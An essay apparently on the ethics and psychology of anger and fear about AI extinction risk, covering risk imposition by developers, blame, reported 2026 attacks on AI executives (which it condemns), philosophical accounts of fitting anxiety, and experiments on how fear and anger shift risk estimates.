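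A more serious difficulty is that almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. A man who drives to the shop for milk might kill a cyclist. If people had a right never to be put at risk, everyone would have to stay at home. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two possible solutions. One is to say that only risks above some threshold violate people's rights. The other is to let people infringe the right but owe compensation. The article finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the difficulty seems to rule out such a right unless someone can say where the threshold should be.

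Whether developers are wronging people depends partly on how large the risk from AI is, or on how large they believe it to be. The exact threshold for acceptable risk hardly matters if the risk is 10%, because a far lower threshold would still allow people to drive, cook and fly, but it matters a great deal if the risk is one in a hundred million.

Compensation is less useful when the risk is extinction. Endörfer argues that prohibiting a risky activity that brings large benefits often means giving up too much, and that requiring compensation for the resulting harms could be an important part of a compromise. An insurer can pay an injured cyclist, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. According to *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, it can be wrong to impose a risk of harm that people could not realistically repair. That would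 count against risking extinction. But nobody can repair a cyclist's death either, so any such rule needs some way of allowing people to drive.

Steigleder (2012) points out in *Risk and Rights* that people who impose risks have rights too, and that an account that considered only those at risk would be one-sided. Drivers can easily accept this, since they put each other at similar risk and most of them gain from being able to drive. With AI, a few companies decide for everyone. They could reply that elected governments have allowed their work, which is a kind of consent, but most of the people at risk cannot vote in the countries where those companies are based.

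These accounts differ on what makes risky behaviour wrong, but under all of them, a developer who accepts that the chance of extinction is one in ten needs an unusually good justification for taking that risk.

### If stopping would make things worse

*Aptness Isn't Enough* (Paytas, 2022) describes anger as presenting its target as having harmed or threatened something "without a legitimate excuse". An AI developer might have such an excuse, which would count against anger at her. She may believe that if her company stopped, less careful rivals would build the same systems anyway.

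Suppose she is right, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% with her company's safety work but would be 12% if the company didn't exist. Everyone, including Ruth, is then safer because the company exists. A passenger who grabs the wheel when a bus driver faints also endangers people without asking them, and nobody ought to be angry with him. Even Jonas, who thought nobody may gamble with humanity's existence to improve life, allowed it to prevent an equal disaster. But if the company's arrival makes its rivals hurry and the risk rises to 15%, the developer has made things worse.

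If she is wrong but has good evidence for her belief, she has an excuse, and Ruth should be less angry with her. The excuse is weaker if she believes it mainly because the work is fascinating and well paid. The belief also can't be true of every company that relies on it. If four companies each go ahead because they think the other three are less careful, at least three are mistaken, and each company gives the others a reason to continue.

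Ruth can judge the developer's motives by how the company behaves. A developer who builds dangerous systems only because others would do it has good reason to support rules that bind every company, to share safety research with rivals, and to tell the public how large she thinks the risk is. If her company lobbies against such rules, it can hardly defend its work by saying that nothing will stop the others, because it is opposing rules that might.

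The bus comparison also changes if the driver is healthy and has lost control because several passengers are fighting over the wheel. Each of them may be right that letting go now would make a crash more likely, but the people in the back still have a complaint against all of them.

### Who or what to be angry with

Executives are the clearest targets of anger, because they make the decisions and some of them have warned of the danger themselves. But it would be a mistake to be angry with them for the warning. Paytas describes a tyrant who kills a messenger for bringing bad news, although the messenger has done nothing wrong. A safety researcher who tells the public about a 10% risk is also a messenger. If he helps build the systems, Ruth may be angry with him for that, but she should be grateful for the warning.

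Anger at a company is useful when no single person made the decision. One team trains the model, another tests it, the sales staff promise it by June, and the board approves the release. Perhaps none of them did anything very bad, but the company still released a system that it had not tested properly. Being angry with the company is no reason to shout at employees who had no part in the release.

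Governments might deserve more of the anger if companies are stuck in a race, because only governments can make all the companies slow down together. A minister who believes the 10% figure and does nothing is like a safety inspector who knows a bridge is weak and leaves it open. Ruth has a particular claim on her own government, which is supposed to act for her. Blaming ministers does not excuse the companies, especially if the companies have been asking those ministers not to regulate them.

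Anger at the AI itself is stranger than anger at its developers, though people do get angry with machines. In *Rage Against the Machine*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Elizabeth Cargile Williams describes fuming at a supermarket checkout that registers the wrong weights, locks up and calls an attendant to check for theft. The supermarket chose to put preventing theft ahead of its customers' time, so it deserves some of the anger. ChatGPT is a harder case, because its designers don't directly determine what it writes.

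Williams draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who distinguished treating someone as a participant in a relationship from treating them as something to manage. We can resent a colleague because we can argue with her about how we should treat each other, and either of us can persuade the other. Williams thought that ChatGPT could imitate such an argument but not take part in one. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so that judgment may need to be reconsidered.

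In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that people have some reason to blame AI systems. They assume that many of them have something like beliefs and goals and can act on them, but they point out that toddlers do too. They don't think blame could give an AI system what it deserves, because it is hard to see how blame would hurt it. But blame can also be useful, for example by changing how its target behaves in future.

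That claim is about what blame achieves, so it gives Ruth no reason to think that anger at an AI system would be apt. Altehenger and Menges themselves say that it could make sense to blame a system that is not blameworthy, much as a parent may tell off a two-year-old who isn't really at fault. Ruth's complaint is about a decision people made, to build such systems without asking everyone else.

### The desire for payback

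Critics of anger often say that it always includes a wish to hurt someone. Seneca, the Roman Stoic, described it as "raging with a most inhuman lust for weapons, blood, and punishment". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that anger involves wanting the offender to suffer. The angry person may believe that the suffering will somehow undo the harm, or may want to lower the offender's status. Nussbaum concludes that the anger is not apt in either case, because the belief is false and status is a bad thing to care about so much.

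If she is right, Ruth's case is especially weak. Humiliating an executive would not make anyone safer, and since no catastrophe has happened, there isn't even a harm for revenge to undo.

Srinivasan replies that angry people often want acknowledgement rather than revenge. If a friend betrays her, she may want the friend to recognise the pain she has caused, which may hurt the friend, but she doesn't want the friend to break a leg. Rapstine gives the example of a driver who is furious at being cut off but may calm down as soon as the other driver waves an apology, although nobody has suffered.

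Paytas doubts that angry people only want the offender to understand what he did wrong. If they did, they would be happy to send him a thoughtful, objective note explaining it. Most would find that much less satisfying than saying something that stings. Paytas thinks hostility distinguishes anger from disappointment, and that people who want only recognition are disappointed or disapproving.

Rapstine takes a position between them, agreeing with Srinivasan that anger need not include a wish for payback but holding that it is always hostile, even when the angry person wants only recognition. This seems right, and it lets Ruth test her anger. She can imagine that an executive she is angry with loses his fortune and reputation while his company carries on as before. Then she can imagine that he keeps both, admits he had no right to take the risk, and stops taking it. If the first outcome appeals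 to her more, Nussbaum's criticism applies to her.

Nussbaum makes an exception for what she calls transition-anger, the thought "How outrageous! Something must be done about this." Someone who marches outside an AI company's office to demand a law may feel this. Paytas doubts that transition-anger is really anger, but if it isn't, the objection may not apply to much of what people call anger at AI companies.

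### The damage to judgment

Glen Pettigrove, another philosopher, objects that even moral anger makes people reason badly. He takes psychological studies to show that someone angry about work is more likely to kick the cat and also "more likely to believe the cat deserves it". According to Paytas, angry people also rely more on stereotypes, think worse of outsiders, decide hastily and see malice where someone's motives are unclear.

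These habits could easily mislead someone about AI companies, whose motives are often unclear. An angry reader may take a company's warning about its own model for advertising, and may take the company's silence for a cover-up. Sceptics who are angry with advocates for frightening the public can misjudge the advocates' motives in the same way. Anger can also make a danger seem smaller, since angry people tend to give lower estimates of risk than frightened people do.

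Srinivasan accepts that anger may have such effects but thinks how bad they are is largely an empirical question. She also thinks critics have to weigh them against what anger can teach people. The poet Audre Lorde wrote that anger could clarify women's view of their own oppression. Someone used to companies making decisions for her might notice only when she got angry that they had no right to make this one. Srinivasan adds that apt anger may be valuable in itself, as a way of appreciating an injustice. She says nobody has shown that people must give it up whenever doing so would help them judge the evidence more neutrally.

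Her reply is a good defence of being angry, but Pettigrove's objection still matters when people make estimates. A judge may be right to be angry about a crime, but she still has to keep that anger out of her decision about whether the defendant committed it. Similarly, Ruth can be angry with a company and still ask a calmer friend to read its safety report with her.

### Bad effects and the charge of changing the subject

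Seneca's best-known complaint about anger is that it leads to murders, ruined cities and the destruction of whole nations. In 2026, people who worried about anger at AI companies could cite recent events.

Police say a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman at about 4 a.m. on 10 April. It set a gate on fire, but nobody was hurt (Bloomberg Government, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). CP24's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, and that he had written about AI's risk to humanity. Gunfire struck the same house a few days later, according to Barr's *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026).

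Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, describe a surge of threats in the months that followed. On 15 April a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed". The same month another man allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic's employees.

These events are weaker evidence about anger than they seem. The man accused of the firebombing has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Anger may not have been the main emotion either. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that linked support for political violence among American adults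 to fear of technology. Hopelessness may also play a part. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, experts told Combs (2026) that talk of AI as inevitable can make people desperate. A handful of attacks and threats is also little evidence of how anger affects the far larger number of people who feel it without threatening anyone.

Besides endangering their targets, the attacks may have made it harder for everyone else to learn about the dangers of AI. Ellis and colleagues report that some executives are reconsidering how they talk about their products, and these executives may become less willing to discuss the dangers in public.

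Srinivasan argues that critics who cite anger's effects have changed the subject, though she doesn't deny that anger can make things worse. She imagines someone angrily confronting an unfaithful partner, who replies, "you shouldn't get angry because it's just going to make me cheat more." This may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, and it gives the injured person something else to be angry about. An executive would do much the same if he told Ruth that public anger makes it harder for his company to work on safety. He might be right, but he would not have explained what entitles him to put her at risk.

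Srinivasan therefore asks critics to explain why the bad effects of apt anger should always outweigh its aptness. She allows that they sometimes do, and that people may then have to let go of their anger to get anything done. But she regards this as a sacrifice, and thinks it is an injustice to make victims of oppression choose between feeling apt anger and improving their lives. The point about injustice applies less well to Ruth, who lives comfortably and faces the same risk as everyone else, including the executives. It could apply better to someone whose complaints the companies ignore because of who she is.

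Srinivasan says explicitly that she is not defending violence, and that most adults can be angry without hurting anyone. She thinks that when violence is wrong, it is presumably because it breaks a moral rule, perhaps one against needlessly harming people, and not because of its bad consequences. She accepts that someone who can't get angry without getting violent should not get angry. The conditions for apt anger concern only whether someone has done wrong and how angry to be about it, so anger can be apt without justifying violence. For example, a father who is rightly furious with a drunk driver has no right to burn down the driver's house.

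People may use force in self-defence only against an immediate attack, when nothing gentler would work and force might stop it. Setting fire to an AI executive's house meets none of these conditions, even if the attacker claims to be defending humanity. Other people at his company and its rivals would go on building AI, and anyone who objects can still campaign, vote, protest or sue.

### Whether aptness is enough

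Paytas accepts that some anger is accurate but thinks people should still try to rid themselves of it. Paytas argues that people can appreciate an injustice properly without anger, which defenders of anger assume is impossible. Someone who has trained herself out of anger can still feel deep compassion for the victims, disapprove strongly of what happened and demand that the offender stop. Paytas gives the example of the emperor Marcus Aurelius, whose top general, Avidius Cassius, betrayed him. Marcus told his troops that he hoped above all to show Cassius mercy, but he also prepared them to fight if Cassius did not surrender.

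Paytas also argues that an emotion can be accurate and still be bad to have. Envy is accurate when a neighbour has something that one wants and lacks, but few people would defend envy on those grounds. Anger may be similar, because it involves ill will towards another person and destroys the angry person's peace of mind. Paytas expects some readers to reject this comparison and does not rely on it. Compassion and disapproval are still preferable to anger if they can do everything useful that anger does with less risk.

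Srinivasan had already described someone who holds all the correct moral beliefs and does everything she should, but feels nothing about injustice. Srinivasan thinks that person is missing something. Paytas can agree, because the calm person in the argument feels a great deal but lacks hostility. It is harder to show that lacking hostility makes her worse off.

Rapstine has a better answer, that anger goes wrong when it loses its connection with the other feelings involved in valuing someone. The father in the hospital loves his daughter, so he is happy when she plays with her friends, worried when she is ill, grateful to the junior doctor and angry with the senior one. These feelings are all part of valuing her, and it would be odd if morality required him to give one up. On this view, if Ruth is angry on humanity's behalf, she should also be relieved when a new system passes its safety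 tests and grateful to an engineer who delays a release. If good news about safety only irritates her, her anger is no longer about the people she says are at risk.

Paytas could reply that some parents learn to care as much without getting angry, and that the hospital case does not prove they love their children less. So the argument probably shows that nobody is obliged to be angry with AI developers, but it does not show that the developers have done nothing wrong. Martin can think that they are taking an outrageous risk, write to his representative and give money to a campaign without getting angry, so a sceptic would be wrong to take his calm as a sign that there is nothing to object to.

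### From blame to probability

If Ruth's anger meets all of Srinivasan's conditions, someone has done wrong, but it doesn't follow that a catastrophe is likely. Suppose two companies build identical systems and test them equally well, but only one gets the public's permission first. Ruth has more reason to be angry with the other company, though its system is no more dangerous.

Some wrongs do make a catastrophe likelier, and haste is the plainest example. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system has a flaw that would lead to disaster, and thorough testing would catch such a flaw 80% of the time. The remaining risk is:

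10% × 20% = 2%

If the company hurries to beat a rival, and its tests would catch the flaw only 40% of the time, the risk is three times as high:

10% × 60% = 6%

Concealment can have a similar effect. If a company hides a failed test, outside researchers can't look for the cause and regulators don't know to step in. The published evidence also looks more reassuring than it should, so people who rely on it will underestimate the risk.

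Other wrongs are less directly relevant to AI risk. If a company took the illustrator's drawings without permission, that did not make its models harder to control. It might be a sign that the company ignores inconvenient rules, including safety rules, but this is weak evidence, and the company's safety record would be much better evidence.

The haste or the concealment raises the risk, so Ruth would be counting it twice if she raised her estimate again because it made her angry. She would also be reasoning in a circle if she concluded that developers must be wicked because the risk is so high, and then that the risk must be even higher because they are wicked. If she and Martin both learn that a company hid a failed test, he should raise his estimate by as much as she does, even if he never gets angry.

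## How much fear an uncertain catastrophe merits

Ruth and Martin both accept the 10% figure, but many people don't. Suppose Nadia puts the chance that AI will kill everyone in her lifetime at 0.1%, Owen at 2% and Clara at 20%. Most people would say Clara has reason to be afraid. They might tell Nadia to relax, because one in a thousand is a small risk.

A 0.1% chance that advanced AI kills everyone is a small probability, but with about eight billion people alive, it amounts to about 8 million expected deaths, roughly the population of New York City. Whether Nadia should be afraid depends on whether a low probability can make fear unfitting when the outcome is this bad.

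### The Terrible Lottery

Fritz argues in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* (2021) that even tiny risks can merit anxiety. He uses "anxiety" to mean ordinary worry about a particular possibility, such as a gas leak, whether or not the worry is excessive. He judges whether anxiety is fitting by the evidence a person has, so he uses "fitting" roughly as other philosophers use "warranted".

Fritz starts from cases where anxiety is clearly fitting: someone may lose a lot of money, an innocent person is unknowingly risking serious injury, or a valued relationship may be ending. In each case, the outcome would be bad and the anxious person's evidence doesn't settle whether it will happen. Fritz proposes that these two conditions are enough to make anxiety about an outcome fitting.

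Fritz describes a Terrible Lottery to show how unlikely a harm can be while anxiety about it still fits. Someone has entered you against your will, and your name is on one of 1,000 slips of paper. The rest are blank. If your slip is drawn, you must give away your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Fritz thinks anxiety clearly fits here. He then raises the number of slips to 100,000 and thinks some anxiety still fits. He invites anyone who disagrees to imagine a worse penalty.

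Nadia is in much the same position as a player in the first version. If her estimate is right, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Death is worse than three months in solitary confinement, and everyone she knows would die too. So if anxiety fits the lottery, it fits her situation. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction would amount to 80,000 expected deaths.

A sceptic's best reply is that the evidence justifies believing that AI won't cause a catastrophe. Fritz thinks he can rationally believe that Bigfoot will not murder him tonight, so he doesn't count that as a live possibility. But many philosophers think a lottery player should keep an open mind about whether she will lose, however likely that is. To show that extinction by AI is more like murder by Bigfoot than like a lottery win, the sceptic would need a reason to believe that it won't happen, such as good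 evidence that nobody can build a powerful enough system. A low probability is not enough. If Nadia says 0.1% because she can't rule out a catastrophe, she doesn't yet believe that it won't happen.

### Whether a fitting fear is optional

Nadia might accept that anxiety would be fitting and still say that she doesn't have to feel it, just as a restaurant that allows smoking on its patio doesn't require anyone to smoke. Fritz argues that fitting anxiety is more like filing a tax return, which the law requires some people to do.

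He begins with anxiety that is too weak. Suppose he learns that there is a significant chance of a massive ecological disaster, and he feels only the twinge he gets when his niece is about to stub her toe. That twinge doesn't fit the disaster. But if a twinge is too little, someone who feels nothing has also failed to respond as the danger merits.

One could reply that anxiety can be too strong but never too weak. Fritz asks what would explain this asymmetry. Intense anxiety is often unhealthy and faint anxiety usually isn't, but that doesn't affect whether the feeling matches the danger.

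Fritz has since qualified this view in *Why Fittingness Is Only Sometimes Demand-Like* (2023). He accepts that nobody goes wrong by taking no pleasure in a fairly beautiful cupboard door, or by not worrying about fairly worrying news from the stock market. He explains this by arguing that feeling nothing, which he calls apathy, can be fitting too. An emotion is optional when both it and apathy fit. But apathy doesn't fit a wildfire near one's home, so someone who feels no fear of it goes wrong.

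Nadia therefore needs to show that apathy is a fitting response to a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. Her case seems more like the wildfire than the stock market, although the fire is much more likely to reach the house than extinction is to happen.

### Where to set a threshold

Fritz argues that if only fairly serious risks call for anxiety, the threshold must be low and must take account of both how bad an outcome is and how likely it is. He imagines watching a child play with a toy that has a 5% chance of slipping and permanently blinding the child in one eye, while an unbreakable transparent barrier stops him from helping. He thinks it would not be fitting to stay perfectly calm with his mind on that danger. Extinction is fifty times less likely than the injury on Nadia's estimate, but it would kill eight billion people, so it should pass any threshold that the toy passes.

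Some readers will think that calm is fine when the chance of injury is 5%. Fritz asks them to imagine that the toy does blind the child and the onlooker still feels nothing. That reaction plainly doesn't fit the injury. But this shows only that the injury is serious enough to merit distress once it happens, and someone who thinks a 5% chance is too small to worry about can agree.

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson set a higher standard for fear. In a passage that Mason quotes, they count something as dangerous if it is "sufficiently likely and sufficiently bad" that avoiding it merits one's complete and immediate attention. This would explain why ordinary fear of flying seems unfitting. Yet a 0.1% crash rate would be terrible for an airline, since at an airport with 1,000 departures a day, about one plane would crash every day.

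Nadia can point out that her 0.1% covers a whole lifetime rather than a single flight, so it may not merit her full attention this afternoon. She could then say that she has reason to be anxious but not afraid, a distinction Kurth also draws. Clara, whose estimate is 20%, would find this much harder to say.

### Other ways to limit the demand

Fritz finds it odd to say, as some philosophers might, that people have to feel anxious only about dangers they are thinking about, because a self-centred person could then escape any call to be distressed about racial injustice by never thinking about it. This limit wouldn't spare people much anxiety anyway, since viewers of one evening news programme hear about plenty of outcomes that are worse and likelier than the child's injury. And anyone who has estimated the chance of extinction has thought about it.

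Oded Na'aman has argued that an emotion can fittingly fade, as grief does, even if its object stays the same. If anxiety worked like this, Clara could have been anxious enough about AI in 2023 and have no need to be anxious now. Fritz doubts that anxiety works this way. Suppose a woman learns at 8 a.m. that her husband will have a dangerous operation, and she won't hear the result until just after midnight. It would be fitting for her to be more anxious at midnight than at noon, though she has learned nothing new.

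Fritz allows for more change in a later paper, *A Permissive View of Fitting Emotional Change* (2025), which argues that an emotion may fittingly diminish and may also fittingly come back. If this applies to anxiety, Clara may calm down after a year of worrying and become anxious again when a company releases a new model, without being wrong either time.

The most drastic proposal is that anxiety is fitting only when it can help someone decide what to do. Most people's anxiety about AI would then not be fitting, because they have little influence over AI. Fritz objects that being useful is different from being fitting. The proposal also gives the wrong answer for a family who will hear the result of a finished operation in five minutes, since their anxiety is fitting even though nothing they do can change the result.

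### Why nobody should feel all of it

A huge number of other outcomes meet the same two conditions. A person can't rule out getting cancer, losing a job in a recession, having a car accident or seeing their country go to war, so on Fritz's view anxiety fits all of these. He concludes that feeling all the anxiety that fits would be against almost anyone's interests.

Anxiety is unpleasant, so there is always some prudential reason to avoid it. It can still be worthwhile if it makes someone check the stove, or spread their investments in case of a crash they can't prevent. But a given person can do nothing useful about most bad possibilities. A man watching a hostage crisis on television has a faint chance of thinking of exactly the right words to end it, but that doesn't make it prudent for him to worry.

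Fritz argues against two reasons for thinking that fitting anxiety is good for people even when it is useless. The first is that it may be good to respond to the world as it really is. He replies with the case of someone who has just finished a sad book about historical atrocities. If she stops feeling sad by thinking about something else, she will still know what happened, and she will be better off. The second is that anxiety may be part of being a good person. Fritz replies that if someone injected the waiting wife with a drug that removed her anxiety, she would not care about her husband any less.

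Nobody can meet this standard, which may seem to discredit the argument. Fritz answers that people use such standards all the time. For example, we can criticise a set of probability estimates for being inconsistent, though nobody's estimates are perfectly consistent. That is a fair reply, but it makes the standard less useful in arguments about AI. An advocate who tells Nadia that she ought to be more anxious about extinction is right by this standard, but he could say the same about pandemics, asteroids and her cholesterol, so it gives her no reason to put AI first.

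How useful fear is varies much more from person to person. Some anxiety may make someone who drafts AI laws read a bill more carefully. For a retired dentist who has already written to her representative, another hour of worry will probably only upset her.

### When the probability reflects ignorance

A sceptic could argue that the gap between 0.1% and 20% shows that nobody has a real probability to be afraid of. The sceptic could add that advanced AI either will or won't be controllable, and that the percentages only measure how little we know.

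*A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter, 2025) discusses a similar puzzle. If your broker calls to say, "The stock market has just crashed," and then your phone dies, you might be afraid that you have lost all your money, and this seems reasonable. Blatter says that fear is about a probability of harm that is greater than zero and less than one. But you know that your money is already either safe or gone. If fear required a chance that could still go either way, you would know that your fear was a mistake.

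Blatter solves this by basing warrant on how confident your evidence entitles you to be. You can't tell whether the money is safe, so your fear is warranted, even though the outcome is already settled. He defines fitting fear as fear that would still be warranted if you were ideally informed. If you knew what had happened to the money, you would feel relief or sadness instead of fear, so your fear is warranted but not fitting.

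Fear of AI can therefore be warranted even if the percentages reflect only ignorance. Suppose it is impossible to build an AI that could kill everyone, but nobody knows this yet. Nadia, Owen and Clara may all have warranted fears, though none of those fears fits. It is hard to say how much information counts as ideal. If it included knowledge of the future, no fear would ever fit, because a fully informed person would already know whether the harm was coming. Blatter leans towards a more moderate standard.

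Blatter thinks that if someone knew AI was going to kill everyone, dread, terror or despair would be more fitting than fear, because there would be no uncertainty left. An advocate who tells people to be afraid, and to act on their fear, is assuming that the catastrophe can still be avoided.

Disagreement doesn't make the risk go away either. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that Nadia's estimate is the right one, a 9% chance that Owen's is and a 1% chance that Clara's is. Their own estimate should be:

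(90% × 0.1%) + (9% × 2%) + (1% × 20%) = 0.47%

This is nearly five times Nadia's figure, even though they are almost sure she is right. Someone who agrees with Gold that such numbers have no expertise behind them may refuse to average them, but a lack of expertise doesn't justify confidence that the answer is zero.

### How strong the fear should be

Clara's estimate is 200 times as high as Nadia's, but nobody can be 200 times as afraid as someone who is already uneasy. The three estimates are easier to compare as risks of dying during an operation. A patient who hears that the risk is one in a thousand may feel nervous but still sign the consent form. At one in fifty, she will probably want to ask about other treatments. At one in five, she may write letters to her children before the operation. Extinction is far worse than one patient's death, so fear at each estimate could reasonably be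 stronger than the patient's, but it should still increase with the estimate.

The order doesn't determine exactly how much fear is proportionate. If a range of fear levels can be proportionate to the same danger, the ranges for 0.1% and 2% may well overlap, so Nadia and Owen could be equally afraid without either overreacting. The ranges for 0.1% and 20% probably overlap much less.

Fear can also be too weak in how much it motivates someone to act. In an example from Mason, Beatrice's guilt correctly reflects that she has done something very wrong, but she has little desire to make amends, so her guilt as a whole is too weak. Similarly, if Clara shudders at the thought of extinction but has little desire to prevent it, her fear is too weak, however unpleasant it is.

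### The case for fearlessness

Paytas (2021) holds in *Be Not Afraid* that fear, like anger, can be accurate, but that people should still try to stop feeling it. The kind of fear Paytas means combines a bodily reaction to a danger with a desire to avoid it that would not stop at once if the person decided they ought to face the danger.

Paytas imagines the former boxing champion Lennox Lewis leaving a pub after a larger, younger man challenges him to a fight. Lewis's heart is pounding and he wants to go. But he isn't afraid if he is leaving only because a street fight isn't worth the trouble, and would have stepped outside without hesitation had he thought he should. Likewise, Clara might campaign against a risky AI project because she judges it too dangerous, and feel no fear.

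Paytas has three main objections to fear. It makes people less reliable, because they may give in to it when they ought to face a danger. It sets their desires against their judgment. And it shows that they care too much about their own safety. A fearless person can still understand the risks and care deeply about what she might lose.

The third objection doesn't apply to much of the fear of AI, because Paytas limits the argument to threats to oneself, and Ruth may be afraid mainly for her nieces. The second objection is also doubtful when someone's judgment is bad. Suppose Clara works at an AI company and her manager persuades her that she ought to approve a release, but she still dreads doing so. For Paytas, her persistent urge to back out is a defect even if the release is a mistake. But Jones values emotions partly because they don't automatically change to match a person's judgments.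 If the manager's argument was bad, Clara's dread may make her check it.

Paytas presents fearlessness as an ideal but admits that hardly anyone can get rid of fear completely. One exercise Paytas suggests is the Stoic practice of vividly imagining harmful events to fear them less. Jonas and Anders recommended something very similar to make people more afraid. Both effects are possible. Martin might be shaken the first time he pictures an AI catastrophe, but if he did it every morning, as Anders wanted, he could end up calmer than he is now.

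### The three estimates compared

The table shows what each view implies for the three of them, assuming that each has good evidence for their estimate.

| | Nadia (0.1%) | Owen (2%) | Clara (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 8 million | 160 million | 1.6 billion |
| Fritz's two conditions | Anxiety fits | Anxiety fits | Anxiety fits |
| D'Arms and Jacobson's threshold for fear | Doubtful | Arguable | Fear fits |
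| Blatter on evidence | Fear is warranted | Fear is warranted | Fear is warranted |
| Proportionality | Mild fear | Stronger fear | Strongest fear |
| Paytas on threats to oneself | Better to act without fear | Better to act without fear | Better to act without fear |

On most of these views, some fear or anxiety is appropriate at all three estimates, so showing that it is appropriate doesn't show which estimate is right. If Clara gets Nadia to admit that she has reason to be uneasy, Nadia hasn't conceded anything about the 20% estimate. Nor can Nadia argue that a risk of only 0.1% gives Clara nothing to fear. She may be right about the number, but she would need evidence about AI to defend it.

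### Whether calm advocates are insincere

Suppose Clara calmly says there is a 20% chance that everyone will die, then goes out to dinner. A sceptic could justifiably conclude from her calm that she doesn't believe it only if nearly everyone who sincerely believed such a thing were visibly frightened.

There are many reasons why they might not be. Clara may have done what she can for the day and see no benefit in worrying through dinner. She may have been terrified two years ago and since got used to the idea. She may be like the people Carlsmith met, who accepted the argument and felt little, or she may have trained herself to stay calm, as Paytas recommends. A surgeon can sincerely believe that a patient has a one in five chance of dying without feeling afraid.

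Calm might still be slight evidence of insincerity. Suppose 70% of sincere advocates and 90% of insincere ones seem calm in an interview. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. A viewer who thought there was a 20% chance that Clara was insincere should raise it to about 24% after seeing that she seems calm. These figures are invented, but calm would be strong evidence only if very few sincere advocates seemed calm.

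Clara's actions are usually better evidence, though they are easy to misread. Martin can accept the 10% figure and still make larger pension contributions, because he has a 90% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe on that figure and will need money if he grows old. Clara has an 80% chance by her own estimate. It would be more suspicious if she warned the public of a 20% risk but told her company's investors that the risk was negligible.

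Fritz could still say that Clara's calm doesn't fit the danger she describes. That would be a criticism of her feelings, and people can sincerely believe in a danger without feeling the fear it merits. Likewise, a sceptic like Nadia may lie awake worrying about extinction and still sincerely put the chance at 0.1%, since dread often depends very little on the odds.

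## How fear and anger change risk estimates in experiments

Ruth and Martin agree on 10%, but their feelings may have influenced that number. Ruth might have said 5% if she had read the news on a calmer day, or another figure if she had been angry instead of afraid. Psychologists have studied this by comparing the estimates of people who are prone to fear or anger, and by deliberately making people frightened or angry. Fear usually goes with higher estimates of risk, though the link is fairly weak. The results for anger are less consistent, especially when people judge how likely a bad event is.

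### Certainty and control

Early researchers mostly sorted feelings into good and bad. In 1983 Johnson and Tversky gave people newspaper stories that put them in a good or bad mood, then asked how many Americans died each year from causes such as heart attacks. People in a bad mood gave higher numbers. Anger is unpleasant, so on this approach it should also raise estimates.

In *Beyond valence*, Lerner and Keltner (2000) predicted that anger would lower risk estimates. Their appraisal-tendency framework holds that each emotion involves a particular way of appraising a situation. Frightened people feel unsure what will happen and think it depends on circumstances nobody controls, while angry people feel sure about what happened and think somebody was in control of it. People then carry these appraisals over to the next thing they judge. A woman who has just had a near miss on the motorway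 may feel unsure what an odd-looking mole is and unable to do anything about it, while a man who has just argued with his landlord may see it as something a doctor can treat.

Lerner and Keltner first tested this on 97 students. They measured how prone each student was to fear and to anger, then asked for the yearly number of deaths from 12 causes, including strokes and floods. Students prone to one emotion tended to be prone to the other, so the analysis separated the two. Among equally angry students, the more fearful gave higher estimates. Angrier students gave lower estimates than others who were equally fearful. These correlations work out to about 0.24 for fear and −0.20 for anger, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

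The framework could imply that anger at AI companies either lowers or raises risk estimates. If Ruth is angry because people control what happens with AI, she may think they can still prevent a catastrophe, and her estimate should fall. But she may also think those people are reckless, in which case her belief that they are in control could raise her estimate.

Lerner and Keltner also describe two conditions that should stop an emotion from carrying over to other judgments. In one experiment, anger about a crime made people harsher in unrelated cases, but only if the criminal had escaped punishment on a technicality. In another, anger had less influence on people who expected to justify their judgments. Ruth's anger may therefore affect her other judgments for longer if nobody holds the companies to account, and may affect them less if she has to defend her estimate to Martin.

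### The 2001 studies

The same two psychologists reported four more studies in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). In the first, 75 students considered a disease expected to kill 600 people. They could choose a programme that would save 200 for certain or another with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Fearful students tended to prefer the certain option and angry ones were more willing to gamble, whether the options were worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost.

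In the second study, 601 students compared their own chances of experiencing 26 events, such as having a heart attack or marrying someone rich, with the chances of people like them. Fearful students were pessimistic, while angry ones were optimistic, much like happy students. For the third study, the researchers chose 118 students who scored high on one emotion and not on the others. The difference between fearful and angry students was large for ambiguous events, meaning those where it was unclear how predictable or controllable they were, and much smaller for the rest. The researchers had these students answer face to face, in case the earlier optimism had been bravado, and the difference remained.

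Only the fourth study made people afraid or angry. Comparing people who are more or less prone to fear is less conclusive, because they might also differ in other ways, such as how much bad luck they have had. Fear and anger again had opposite effects in the fourth study, and people's sense of control helped to explain them.

In the first and third studies, some results fell just short of statistical significance, even though the researchers used a lenient version of the test. Choosing only students with extreme scores can also give a misleading picture of those in between.

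### Estimates of terrorism after September 2001

Lerner and her colleagues soon tested the framework on a danger that people actually feared. In November 2001, two months after the attacks on New York and Washington, they questioned a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, who answered at home through their televisions. Schneier's *Security Perception* (2008) reports that the researchers had found some news clips about the attacks that frightened people and others that angered them. They randomly assigned each participant to one kind of clip.

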